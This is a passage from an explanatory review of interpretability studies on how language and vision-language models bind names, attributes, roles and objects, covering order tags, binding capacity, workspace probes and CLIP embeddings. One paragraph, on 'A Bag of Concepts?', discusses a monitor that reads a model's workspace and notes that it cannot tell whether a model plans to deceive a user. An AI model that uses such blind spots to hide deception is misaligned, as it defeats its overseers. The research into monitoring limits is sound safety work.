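The reflexive mechanism is useful because a language model only passes information forwards. The vector at "Ann" can't contain "pie", which comes later, so a search for "pie" won't find that vector. The model can instead place a pointer to Ann at the first "pie". The "pie" in the question can then pick up the pointer and pass it to the end of the text. This seems roundabout, since the model must already have singled out Ann to have a pointer to her. The reverse question, "What does Ann love?", allows lexical retrieval because the vector at "pie" can contain information about Ann.

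In an ordinary question all three mechanisms lead to the same name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by patching between texts in which they disagree. With two more clauses, the example works as follows. The first text receives the state, and the second supplies it:

Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Joe loves ale, Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?

Joe loves pie, Ann loves jam, Pete loves ale, Tim loves tea. Who loves pie?

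| What the copied final-token state contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The position "clause 1" | Pete |
| The word "pie" | Ann |
| A pointer to Joe | Joe |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tim |

The answer "Joe" is ambiguous, because the copied state might contain the finished answer rather than a pointer. To rule this out, the researchers used a supplying text whose answer did not occur in the receiving text, for example one in which Max rather than Joe loved pie. Copying the state at the layer in question did not make the model give that answer, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier state must therefore have contained a pointer that had nothing to point to in the receiving text.

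A further experiment supports the proposed route. For questions that need the reflexive mechanism, the researchers blocked attention from the queried word to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, reduced accuracy to 6%. When lexical retrieval was possible, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked attention from the queried word to all the listed items in every layer.

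### Where position fails

With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism accounted for nearly all of Gemma's answers when the copied state pointed to the first or last clause, but only about 20% when it pointed to a clause in the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby clauses, so a state that pointed to clause 9 might produce the name from clause 8 or 11.

The problem grew steadily as Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number of clauses from 3 to 20. Padding the shorter lists to the length of the longest had little effect, so the problem depended mainly on the number of bindings. Probes could easily distinguish the first and last clauses from the others, but the vectors for the middle clauses overlapped. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* likewise found that the addresses for items in the middle of a list are close together.

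The other two mechanisms compensate. The model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the requested item came first in its clause, and mostly on the lexical mechanism when it came last. It used both for an item in the middle, such as "rock music" in "John performed rock music on the piano".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula for the score of the item in clause i:

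score(i) = w × N(i; p, σ) + u (only if i = l) + v (only if i = r)

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest for clauses towards the middle. The weight w is constant, while u and v depend on l and r. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If patching sets p to 6, l to 10 and r to 14, the scores form a broad peak around clause 6 and narrow peaks at 10 and 14. In an unedited text, all three peaks coincide at the correct clause, so it scores clearly higher than its neighbours.

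The researchers fitted the formula to 70% of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and used the rest for validation and testing. They measured how similar the formula's probabilities were to Gemma's, with 1 meaning identical.

| Prediction | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position always exact | 0.85 |
| Exact position alone | 0.44 |
| Every clause equally likely | 0.50 |

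Exact position alone does worse than treating all clauses equally because it puts all the probability on one clause, often the wrong one. How much the other two mechanisms contribute depends on the question. For items at the start of a clause, removing the reflexive term lowered the similarity to 0.69, while removing the lexical term hardly mattered. For items at the end, removing the lexical term lowered the similarity more.

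The researchers fitted the weights separately for each model, task and place in the clause, so the high score supports the general form of the mixture, not one set of weights for all texts. The formula also omits some interactions they observed. For example, the lexical spike grows near the positional hill and shrinks near the reflexive spike. But the overall pattern was the same in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in all ten tasks they gave to two of those models. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) connects the balance between position and content to how a model encodes token positions.

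The mixture also changes in long texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted a total of about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened. Positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. They suggest this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

### Settling the answer before the letter

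Multiple-choice questions require another binding. If the options are "(A) Pete" and "(B) Ann", the model must link B to Ann as well as Ann to pie.

Binding IDs did not explain how Tulu-13b linked letters to options in Feng and Steinhardt's own experiment. They gave the model the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review. They then replaced some of its vectors with those from a prompt in which the two letters were exchanged, but only at the end of each option and the space after it. The model's answers switched almost completely. The words and their order were the same in both prompts, so replacing vectors that contained only a word and an order tag would have made no difference. The copied vectors must have contained the letter itself.

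In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied when models start to use the option letters in multiple-choice questions. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B school science questions with four options, and trained probes to identify the right option from the models' vectors at positions after the list. The probes did well in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in later layers at the words and punctuation that introduce the answer.

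In normal questions, B is always the second option, so a probe might be detecting either the letter or the position. Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, as in "(C) Pete, (A) Ann". Without retraining, the probes at the line break still identified the position of the right option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, they identified the letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to select an option first and determine its letter afterwards.

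Whether the models use the early signal is less clear. Wong and colleagues patched the part of the vector that these probes read. This had a negligible effect on the answer at the line break and a strong effect at the last bracket before the letter. The early signal may be a by-product, or the same information may also travel by another route. A related signal, which appears after each option and indicates whether that option is correct, did affect the output. The researchers swapped the correct option's letter with another option's, then transferred this signal between options with the same letter. This reversed 87% of the drop in the original letter's score in Llama and 45% in Qwen.

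### Is an order tag a symbol?

An order tag is arguably a symbol in the same sense as an address in computer memory. The address 1042 carries no information about the value stored there. The tag for the second clause is likewise independent of Ann and pie, and the model follows it to whatever that clause contains. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identified separate subspaces for order and for words within attention, and tested them with entities that had not been used to find them. Order tags could also help with Jackendoff's problem of 2, since two occurrences of "star" in different clauses would have different tags.

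The main objection is that two things can share an order tag without being related. Dai and colleagues (2024) rewrote their lists so that the objects and boxes had nothing to do with each other, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order tags of the apple and Box E still matched almost as well as before. The tags indicate that both came first, but not that the apple is in the box. If Ann hated pie, she and the pie would presumably still share a tag, and the model would have to record the hatred elsewhere.

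*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts with several relations per entity, such as "Pete loves jam and hates ham. Ann loves pie and hates cod". In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the attributes' vectors formed a grid, with one coordinate for the entity and one for the relation. Jam would be at (1, 1), ham at (1, 2), pie at (2, 1) and cod at (2, 2). Shifting a vector along either coordinate changed the models' preferences as predicted. The grid kept its overall shape when later sentences listed the relations in a different order, so the second coordinate is more than a count of words or clauses.

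Some features of the grid also count against the symbolic reading. Relations with similar meanings had similar coordinates, whereas addresses in a computer are arbitrary. A method for reading the coordinates, when fitted to texts on one subject, often worked poorly on another until the researchers corrected for the change of subject. The grid had a similar layout across subjects but a different location in the model's vector space, so this form of binding is partly domain-specific.

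Neighbouring order tags are also easy to confuse, whereas a computer is no more likely to confuse memory cell 9 with cell 10 than with cell 900. *The Position Curse* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested had difficulty retrieving an item by its position when asked, even in very short lists. A model may therefore use Ann's place in the text to find her, but still struggle to say who came second.

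The value of a variable must also be able to change. If Pete and Ann swap preferences halfway through the text, the original order no longer leads to the right answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that the main studies of order tags did not include such changes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) found attention circuits that handle a swap of objects between boxes, but tested them with only one swap per text.

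*Seeing to Generalize* (2026), which found more symbolic binding in models trained on images, uses "symbolic" to mean matching by content rather than by position. Order tags are symbolic in a limited and almost opposite sense. Like addresses in a computer, they are pointers that do not depend on content, and they work for any familiar name or food. But they fall short of the exact symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, because neighbouring tags interfere with each other and a tag alone does not specify who loves what.

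## When several bindings must be held at once

In the texts about Pete and Ann, every name and food had its own token, and each question was about only one pair. Binding is harder when one token belongs to two pairs, or when the model must pick the right pair from many.

### Two people at one token

Attention heads copy information forwards, so the vectors in one person's description may also contain information about someone mentioned earlier. In April 2026, Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey investigated this by giving Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight people and training a probe to read each person's trait from the vectors at the full stops.

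Their probe had several classifiers, called slots, and learned which one to use for each combination of token and person. Averaged over all tokens and people, it identified the right trait 29.7% of the time with one slot, 47.0% with two, and 54.2% with three, while further slots added little. The probe used one slot for the person the text was currently describing and another for the person described just before. These slots read largely separate directions, so Alice's trait is represented differently in her own description than in the next person's. The averages are low because the probe could recover little about people further back, except for the first person in the list.

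Patching showed when the model uses the second form. Here is a shortened version of one list:

Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave.

When asked who came after Alice in the first list, the model should answer "Bob". Bogdan and Lindsey made a second list in which they swapped Alice and Carol, so that David came after Alice. They then copied the states at Bob's and David's sentences from the second run into the first. Those two sentences have the same words and positions in both lists, so the copied states differ from the originals only in what they contain about the preceding people. Copying them made "David" more likely and "Bob" less likely. The effect was larger through the attention keys than through the value vectors, which is expected if a head attends to the token marked "the previous person was Alice".

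The model also uses this information to compare neighbours. When the question was whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits, the researchers added a direction meaning "the previous person was uncool" to the vector at "cool", and the model became more likely to answer yes. This worked when they changed the input to the feedforward networks, which can combine two facts at one token, but not when they changed only the key and value vectors.

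Simpler questions gave a different result. The researchers gave the model a list in which Alice was not tall, then replaced its states at Bob's sentence with those from a list in which she was. This barely changed whether the model answered that someone was tall, but replacing the states at Alice's own sentence did change the answer. The same was true when the model had to name the tall character. A probe can therefore find Alice's height at Bob's sentence, and the model can use it to compare Alice with Bob, but not to recall that Alice is tall. This matters little in ordinary text, because the model can still use Alice's own sentence.

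### Two subjects and one object

Bogdan and Lindsey then wrote sentences in which two bindings meet at one token:

Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

They supplied the beginning of an answer, such as "Alice is the one who consumes", and the model had to give the next word immediately. Each pair of sentences leads to four questions:

| Person | Prepares | Consumes |
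|---|---|---|
| Alice | food | drinks |
| Bob | drinks | food |

The difficulty resembles that of the coloured shapes. Because "food" comes after both names, the model has to make the links at "food" or later. If it simply added up the people and verbs at each object, both objects would receive the same sum:

food: Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

drinks: Bob + prepares + Alice + consumes

Two control versions remove this difficulty. One states each binding in its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", which gives each binding its own object token. The other puts the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". This version still has two people and one object, but the model can record at "Alice" that she prepares food and at "Bob" that he consumes it. Most models were nearly perfect on the first version and did much better on the second than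 on the original. Their errors on the original therefore did not come from the words or the questions.

A model that guessed between food and drinks would score 50%, but even a score of 75% would not show that a model can hold both bindings. A model that recorded only who prepares what would answer both questions about preparing correctly and guess on the two about consuming, for an average of (100 + 100 + 50 + 50)/4 = 75%.

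Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Four larger open-weight models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B) also made frequent errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Newer models have appeared since, so these failures may no longer be typical.

It is not clear how the successful models did it, because outside researchers cannot inspect their internal states. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that a model might form one vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", and keep both at "food". This would resemble Smolensky's binding of roles and fillers. The model might instead keep the two pairs in separate slots, or avoid the problem by recording one pair at "food" and the other at the full stop.

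A model that writes out its reasoning can also restate the first sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", which is the easy control version. The test prevented this by requiring an immediate answer, so a model that fails it may still understand the sentence when it can write out its reasoning first.

### How many pairs a model can recall

Longer lists pose a different problem. Each pair has its own tokens, but the model must keep more pairs apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists that assigned a one-word task to each of K entities, then asked which task one of the entities had. Guessing among all the possible tasks would be right 4% of the time.

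They defined capacity relative to how well a model recalls a single pair. If p(K) is the share of correct answers with K pairs and b is the chance level, the model retains this fraction of its performance:

r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (p(1) − b)

Capacity, written K₅₀, is the number of pairs at which r falls to one half. For a model that recalls a single pair 96% of the time, this is the point at which it gets 50% right. A K₅₀ of 20 therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably hold 20 pairs. To describe how recall falls, Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted the curve

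r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K/K₅₀)^β)

where a larger β means a steeper fall. With a K₅₀ of 20, a model with β = 1.8 would retain 90% of its single-pair performance up to about six pairs, but one with β = 1 only up to about two. The measured values of β ranged from 0.5 to 1.8.

Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with the number of parameters N roughly as

K₅₀ = c × N^0.82

where c is a constant. Doubling a model's size would multiply its capacity by 2^0.82, or about 1.8. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent was 0.67 to 1.25, which corresponds to a factor between 1.6 and 2.4.

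A broader comparison of 30 models did not show such a regular pattern. It measured capacity more coarsely, as the smallest tested number of pairs at which recall fell below the halfway point, and could not measure capacities above 24 pairs.

| Family | Parameters, in billions | Capacity, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 3, 10, at least 24, 16 |

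Pythia models hardly improved over a 29-fold increase in size. The median capacity was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones, although the two groups overlapped. The groups differ in data, architecture and training methods, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences matters.

The lowest scores are close to what a model could get without binding anything. A model that picked one of the listed tasks at random would be right 100% of the time with one pair, 50% with two and 33% with three. Its halfway point would be 52%, so its measured capacity would be 2, which is only slightly worse than a capacity of 3.

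The two measurements also disagree about some models. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, had a capacity of 10 in the broad comparison and 38 in the more detailed one. The GPT-2 models had measurable capacities in the broad comparison but did too poorly on a single pair to qualify for the detailed one.

Ravulapalli and Chadha are cautious about their formula because they found it after examining the data, the 11 models come from only four families, and no study designed to test it has yet replicated the result. Text length also increased with the number of pairs, so it may have contributed to the result, although length had little effect in the padding tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

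The formula seems to underestimate the capacity of very small models. It predicts a capacity of 0.14 pairs for a transformer with 5 million parameters, but one that Ravulapalli and Chadha trained directly on the task handled about 3.7, by a somewhat different measure. The detailed measurements stop at 3 billion parameters, so they can't be used to estimate the capacity of today's largest models.

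Capacity also differs from resistance to distraction. With eight pairs, inserting 256 tokens of unrelated text before the question lowered median recall from 54% to 20%. The same filler lowered a typical model's recall by 14 percentage points when there was only one pair to remember, so part of the drop doesn't depend on the number of bindings.

Old values of the same variable also cause interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models with between 0.6 billion and more than 600 billion parameters on lists that repeatedly overwrote earlier values. Accuracy declined steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interference, without levelling off. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that models gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating an entity's state as they read. This may explain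 the decline, because outdated values would still be available to compete with the current one.

Many tasks require a model to get several bindings right at once, which is stricter than requiring one. If a model has a 90% chance of recalling each of five bindings, its chance of getting all five right could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how often the errors occur together. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

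### Information that a model has but does not use

A low recall score has two possible explanations. The model may have lost the binding, or it may have kept the binding but failed to access it. Ravulapalli and Chadha express this as

p = b + (1 − b) × s × a

where s is the chance that the model retained the binding and a is the chance that it can access a binding it has retained. A model that loses half its bindings (s = 0.5, a = 1) gets exactly the same score as one that keeps them all but can reach only half (s = 1, a = 0.5). To distinguish these cases, researchers have to examine the model's internal states.

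In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters on the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. The models read a series of letters and had to decide whether each one matched the letter N places earlier. In the 2-back version, the correct response to the last letter of "r, t, k, r" is "no match", because the letter two places back is t. The r three places back is a *lure*, a matching letter in the wrong place. To reject it, a model must keep letters bound to their positions.

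In the 2-back task, the median model wrongly accepted 79% of lures that were one place off, but only 4% of other non-matching letters. Yet the models' residual streams contained the information needed to tell lures from true matches. A probe trained on them scored a true match above a lure nearly 100% of the time, while the models' own preference for answering "match" did so only 63% of the time (chance is 50%). When a model wrongly accepted a lure, the probe still classified it as a lure in 95% of cases.

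Gong then tested two explanations for the errors. The first was that attention was too spread out, but making it more focused in the three most important heads made almost no difference. The second was that other letters were interfering with the decision. Gong removed half of the information about the identity of every earlier letter except the one N places back, and performance improved in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In Qwen2.5-14B, sensitivity (where 0 is chance) rose from 1.60 to 3.38 on the 3-back task, higher than its score of 2.42 on the easier 2-back task without the intervention.

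This is good evidence that interference from other letters causes many of the errors. It doesn't show that the edited models began to use the positional information the probe found, because weakening the lures also makes the models less likely to choose them. The edit isn't a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know which letter to protect.

A model's ability to use a piece of information can therefore depend on the question, as with Alice's height, or on the competing answers, as with the lures.

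### Concepts without roles

Information may also be present in a form that a model cannot readily put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for finding the concepts a model is ready to verbalise. For each vocabulary token, the method finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce that token then or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any point, and they can represent concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

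Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations a workspace because the model seems to draw on it for flexible reasoning. With the workspace suppressed, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The method produces a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but does not show how they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace has further structure that the list does not show.

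*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the workspace records who does what to whom. The work was motivated by proposals to monitor AI systems by reading the workspace. A monitor that detected only the concepts "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" could not distinguish a model planning to deceive the user from a user planning to deceive the model.

Their test sentences varied role and word order separately. After each sentence, they asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" and measured the probability of each answer. One set gave these results:

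| Sentence | "doctor" | "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% |

The model preferred the right answer each time, though it was less certain when the lawyer treated the doctor.

Dawlah and colleagues then trained probes to read a person's role from the vector at the end of the sentence. They compared probes on the whole residual stream, the workspace part, everything outside the workspace, and a random part the same size as the workspace. Guessing would be right half the time.

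| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The workspace contained less readable information about roles than a random part of the same size, and more flexible probes did not reverse this. At least for these sentences, the words that the method reads from the workspace form something close to an unordered set.

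It is less certain that the models bind without using the workspace. In two of the models, the researchers found directions that changed which person the model named. But pushing along these directions did not alter the difference between sentences with opposite roles any more than pushing towards someone absent from the sentence, such as a chef. This suggests that the directions affect the answer without affecting the binding. However, the editing method failed a check. Replacing "doctor" with "nurse" in the workspace should have changed the answer noticeably, but it shifted the probability by less than half a percentage point in every model, so the edits may have been too weak.

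When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active workspace directions at the person's token, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%. Its accuracy was still 92% on questions about which participant matched a professional cue, and removing random directions did almost no damage. The workspace therefore seems to contribute to binding in this model. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only one of the three given extra training to follow instructions, and is also larger than the other Gemma model, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters.

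The high scores for the whole residual stream are also limited evidence, because the probes were tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on. When the researchers trained a probe on the pairs doctor/nurse and teacher/student and tested it on driver/passenger, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, well below chance. They attribute this to how they set up the probe. At the person's own token, accuracy on an unfamiliar pair was between 59% and 64%, which is only weak evidence of a code for "agent" that stays the same whoever fills the role.

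## Whether a binding method learned in one domain works in another

Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so a probe that fails on unfamiliar people doesn't show that the model fails on them too. Training a model to bind in one kind of material and then examining how it binds in another is more informative. In one such experiment, reported in *Seeing to Generalize* in February 2026, a small transformer learned a retrieval task from text, then from images, and then returned to text.

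### From text to images and back

The task links colours to shapes and shapes to numbered items, as in this short example:

```
red circle, green star, blue cross
star = item 5, cross = item 2, circle = item 9
red?
```

In one problem, the red shape is the circle and the circle goes with item 9, so the answer for the red shape is item 9. The 12-layer transformer trained on lists of up to eight objects, with the pairs in random order, and solved problems of this size perfectly. On text problems with more than eight objects, up to 32, its accuracy averaged 37.2%.

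The researchers then replaced the first line with pictures of coloured shapes. A pretrained image encoder turned the pictures into vectors, which the transformer received in place of the words. After this stage, they trained the transformer on a mixture of 20% picture problems and 80% text problems, and finally on text alone. The training problems still never contained more than eight objects, but the transformer's accuracy on the longer text lists was now 69.5%.

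### Why position is enough for text

In the text problems, a colour always comes right before its shape, and the text-trained model relied on the pair's shared position in the list. At "red" in the question, it found the earlier "red" and copied its position, which was first. At "circle" in the second line, it found the earlier "circle", copied the same position and passed it on to "item 9". At the final token, it then looked for the item with the matching position. This method still works when the pairs are shuffled, since a colour and its shape move together. But it may fail on a ninth pair if the model has learned to use only eight positions.

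In the picture problems, a red circle could be anywhere in the image, and its location had no reliable relation to the order of the tokens. The researchers hypothesise that this made the shortcut useless and forced the model to match colours and shapes by content. They leave it to future work to establish which properties of images cause the change.

To find out which method a model used, they patched its state between texts in which the methods lead to different answers, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had done. A second text might contain the same pairs in another order, with different items:

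```
blue cross, red circle, green star
circle = item 4, star = item 7, cross = item 1
green?
```

Suppose the experimenter copies the state at the final token from this text into the first one, which asks about red.

| What the copied state contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The position "third pair" | item 2 |
| The colour green or the shape star | item 5 |
| The finished answer | item 7 |
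| Nothing that affects retrieval | item 9 |

All four models trained only on text relied mainly on position to find an item, while the 11 models also trained on images, which used three different image encoders, relied mainly on matching by content. Consistent with this, probes could not recover the colour from the vector at the shape's token in the text-trained models, so these models had apparently never represented "red circle" as a unit. The image-trained models copied the colour to that token. Some then used the colour to find the item, and others used the shape.

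### How much of the gain came from images

A picture takes up many more tokens than two words, so image training might have helped simply by exposing the model to longer sequences. To test this, the researchers also trained models on text whose pairs were separated by 100 blank tokens that the models could not attend to.

| Training | Accuracy with more than eight objects | Main method |
|---|---|---|
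| Text | 37.2% | position |
| Text, then text with blanks | 57.5% | position, with some matching by content |
| Text, images, text | 69.5% | content |
| Text, images, text, then text with blanks | 83.6% | content |

Longer sequences explain part of the gain but apparently not all of it. How much remains is uncertain, because the image training started from models that had already trained with blanks. That makes 57.5% the fairer baseline for 69.5%, and reduces the gain from 32 percentage points to 12. With standard errors of 3.3 and 6.8 points, the 12-point difference is not very reliable. The 26-point gap between the two models that finished with blanks is stronger evidence.

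The image-trained models also did an extra text exercise, naming the shape that went with a colour or vice versa. None of the comparison models did this exercise without the images. The exercise itself might have led the models to store colours with shapes, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of images.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Seeing to Generalize* compares three generations of Alibaba's Qwen language models with their vision-language versions, which can also process pictures. In a text-only task, the models were given a food that someone liked and had to find the city where that person lived, using lists of up to 400 entries. The accuracies come from the paper's workshop version. The ratios compare how strongly the models match by content with how strongly they match by position.

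| Generation | Accuracy, language model | Accuracy, vision-language version | Ratio, language model | Ratio, vision-language version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6% | 30.8% | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 48.2% | 63.5% | 1.82 | 2.46 |

Both measures rose in every generation, most in Qwen3. But the ratio rose more in Qwen2 than in Qwen2.5, while accuracy in Qwen2 hardly changed. Three pairs of models are too few to establish that the change in method caused the improvement, especially since the two versions in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training.

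### Places in a picture as tags

To answer questions about a picture, vision-language models use the positions of objects in the picture. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of several objects, each with a caption that described all but one object, and had the model continue the caption. At the final token, the vectors in layers 19 and 20 grouped by the location of the undescribed object, whatever its colour and shape. By layers 23 to 27, they grouped by its colour and shape. The model seems to compute the object's location first and then use it to retrieve the object's features, much as language models use an order tag to retrieve a word.

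Patching experiments identified attention heads for both steps. In one test, the researchers ran the model on a picture of two objects and on a second picture with the objects swapped, then copied the output of individual heads at the final token from the second run into the first. Some heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, pushed the model towards the object that the caption had already described. This is the expected result if these heads carry a location, because the location copied from the second run is where the already described object sits in the first picture. Heads that retrieve colours were in slightly later layers.

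Assouel and colleagues also swapped the location tags of two objects, using the same kind of addition and subtraction that Feng and Steinhardt had used for names and attributes. They changed only the attention keys, not the content that attention heads copy. When they asked the model for the colour of one shape, it gave the colour of the other 93–99% of the time. In a later version of the work, they describe three stages instead of two and report them in several model families.

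These results seem to conflict with the idea that images make position useless, and they weaken the general claim that image training replaces positional tags with matching by content. They may still be compatible with the findings of *Seeing to Generalize*, which measured how models bind in text after training on images, where position meant a place in a list. A model could stop relying on list positions in text and still use locations to retrieve things from a picture.

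### Two sources of spatial information

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (March 2026) investigated where a vision-language model's location tags come from, since either its image encoder or its language model could produce them. They showed models pictures of three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of another.

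Most of the information came from the image encoder. Probes could recover an object's place in the row almost perfectly from the encoder's output, before the language model had processed it. They could also recover it from the background above and below the object. Exchanging only the vectors of the left and right squares did not reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, but when the researchers also exchanged the surrounding strips of background, the model answered with the square on the opposite side.

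The language model can supply a second set of tags. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's spatial information by replacing each square's vectors with those of a square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's vectors with those of an empty picture. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance. Exchanging only the squares' vectors in layers 11 to 20 now switched the answers. The language model had therefore built its own order tags at the objects' tokens, as it does at words in a text. This mechanism had only a minor role with normal pictures.

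This is limited evidence that one mechanism handles both words and pictures. The language model can tag objects in pictures in a way that resembles how it treats words, but it usually relies on information from another network.

### Errors in crowded scenes

Researchers became interested in how these models bind partly because of the models' mistakes. Declan Campbell and colleagues reported in 2024 that vision-language models struggle with scenes with many objects, particularly when the objects share features. People also make more errors in conditions that interfere with binding. For example, a model might recognise every colour and shape in a picture of red squares and green circles but still report a green square. Assouel and colleagues traced such errors in Qwen2-VL-7B to failures of the location tags, and could restore correct answers by intervening on the mechanism.

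Newer models do better on simple scenes. Qwen2-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B both scored 100% on Cui and colleagues' artificial pictures. On combined photographs of three objects, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 73%. Because the photographs contained only three objects and all the models tested were fairly small, the results do not show whether today's best models still mix up features in crowded scenes.

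Cui and colleagues also tried to correct errors in ordinary photographs by strengthening the encoder's spatial information. They added the directions their probes had learned to every vector representing the picture, so they did not need to know where the objects were. On questions about whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, this raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 60% to 82% and that of Google's Gemma-3-4b from 53% to 72%. Adding random directions raised accuracy only to 65% and 57%. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose the strength of the edit for each photograph, but a gain remained when they chose it on separate data.

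Directions learned from horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of the errors about vertical arrangements, while directions learned from vertical arrangements corrected 35%. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder uses one code for both. It could also mean that the edit strengthens spatial information in general, without supplying the particular relation needed to answer the question.

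### When a scene has only one vector

The models above keep many vectors for each picture, whereas embedding models such as OpenAI's CLIP turn a whole picture into one vector and a whole caption into another, and use the angle between the two to judge how well they match. CLIP recognises colours and shapes reliably, but when matching captions to pictures it often fails to distinguish "a red square and a blue circle" from "a blue square and a red circle". Yet probes can read the correct pairs of colour and shape from its picture vectors and, separately, from its caption vectors.

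Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, explained this in May 2026. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. A sum of colours and shapes would lose the pairs, but an object's vector contains something more:

scene ≈ object(red square) + object(blue circle)

object(red square) ≈ red + square + remainder

Sums of colour and shape vectors accounted for up to 71% of the variation in picture vectors, and sums of object vectors accounted for up to 84%. The part left over after subtracting the colour and shape vectors encodes which colour goes with which shape. Probes trained on this remainder identified single colours and shapes only 5% of the time, down from 94% before the subtraction, but still identified whole objects 85% of the time, down from 96%.

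The remainder for a new combination is hard to predict. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of the colours and shapes in each scene, leaving some combinations out of the training data. On scenes made only of the missing combinations, the predicted vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but the predicted picture vectors contained the right objects no more than 20% of the time, even when the training data included most combinations. CLIP seems to have a largely separate remainder for each object it has learned, like a network with one unit for red squares and another for red circles. If so, its picture and caption encoders have no common rule for producing matching vectors for an unfamiliar object, which may be why their vectors don't match.

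A model can avoid this limit while still using one vector. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, then tested them on objects that combined features from the training data in new ways. With 400 possible objects, the models had to train on about half of them to recognise new ones reliably. With 125,000, accuracy on new objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%.

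Multiplication described the successful models best, as in Smolensky's scheme and its descendants. A small example shows how multiplying two vectors entry by entry preserves the pairs. Let red and circle both be (1, −1), and blue and square both be (1, 1):

red × square + blue × circle = (1, −1) + (1, −1) = (2, −2)

blue × square + red × circle = (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2)

The formula that fitted best also multiplied across the two objects, with different vectors for the first and second. Among about 500 trained models, the ones that handled new objects well were generally the ones this formula fitted well. This correlation doesn't prove that multiplication causes the models to generalise, but it is what one would expect if they had learned a reusable rule for binding. The same formula recovered almost none of the objects from CLIP's vectors.

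### When only the labels change

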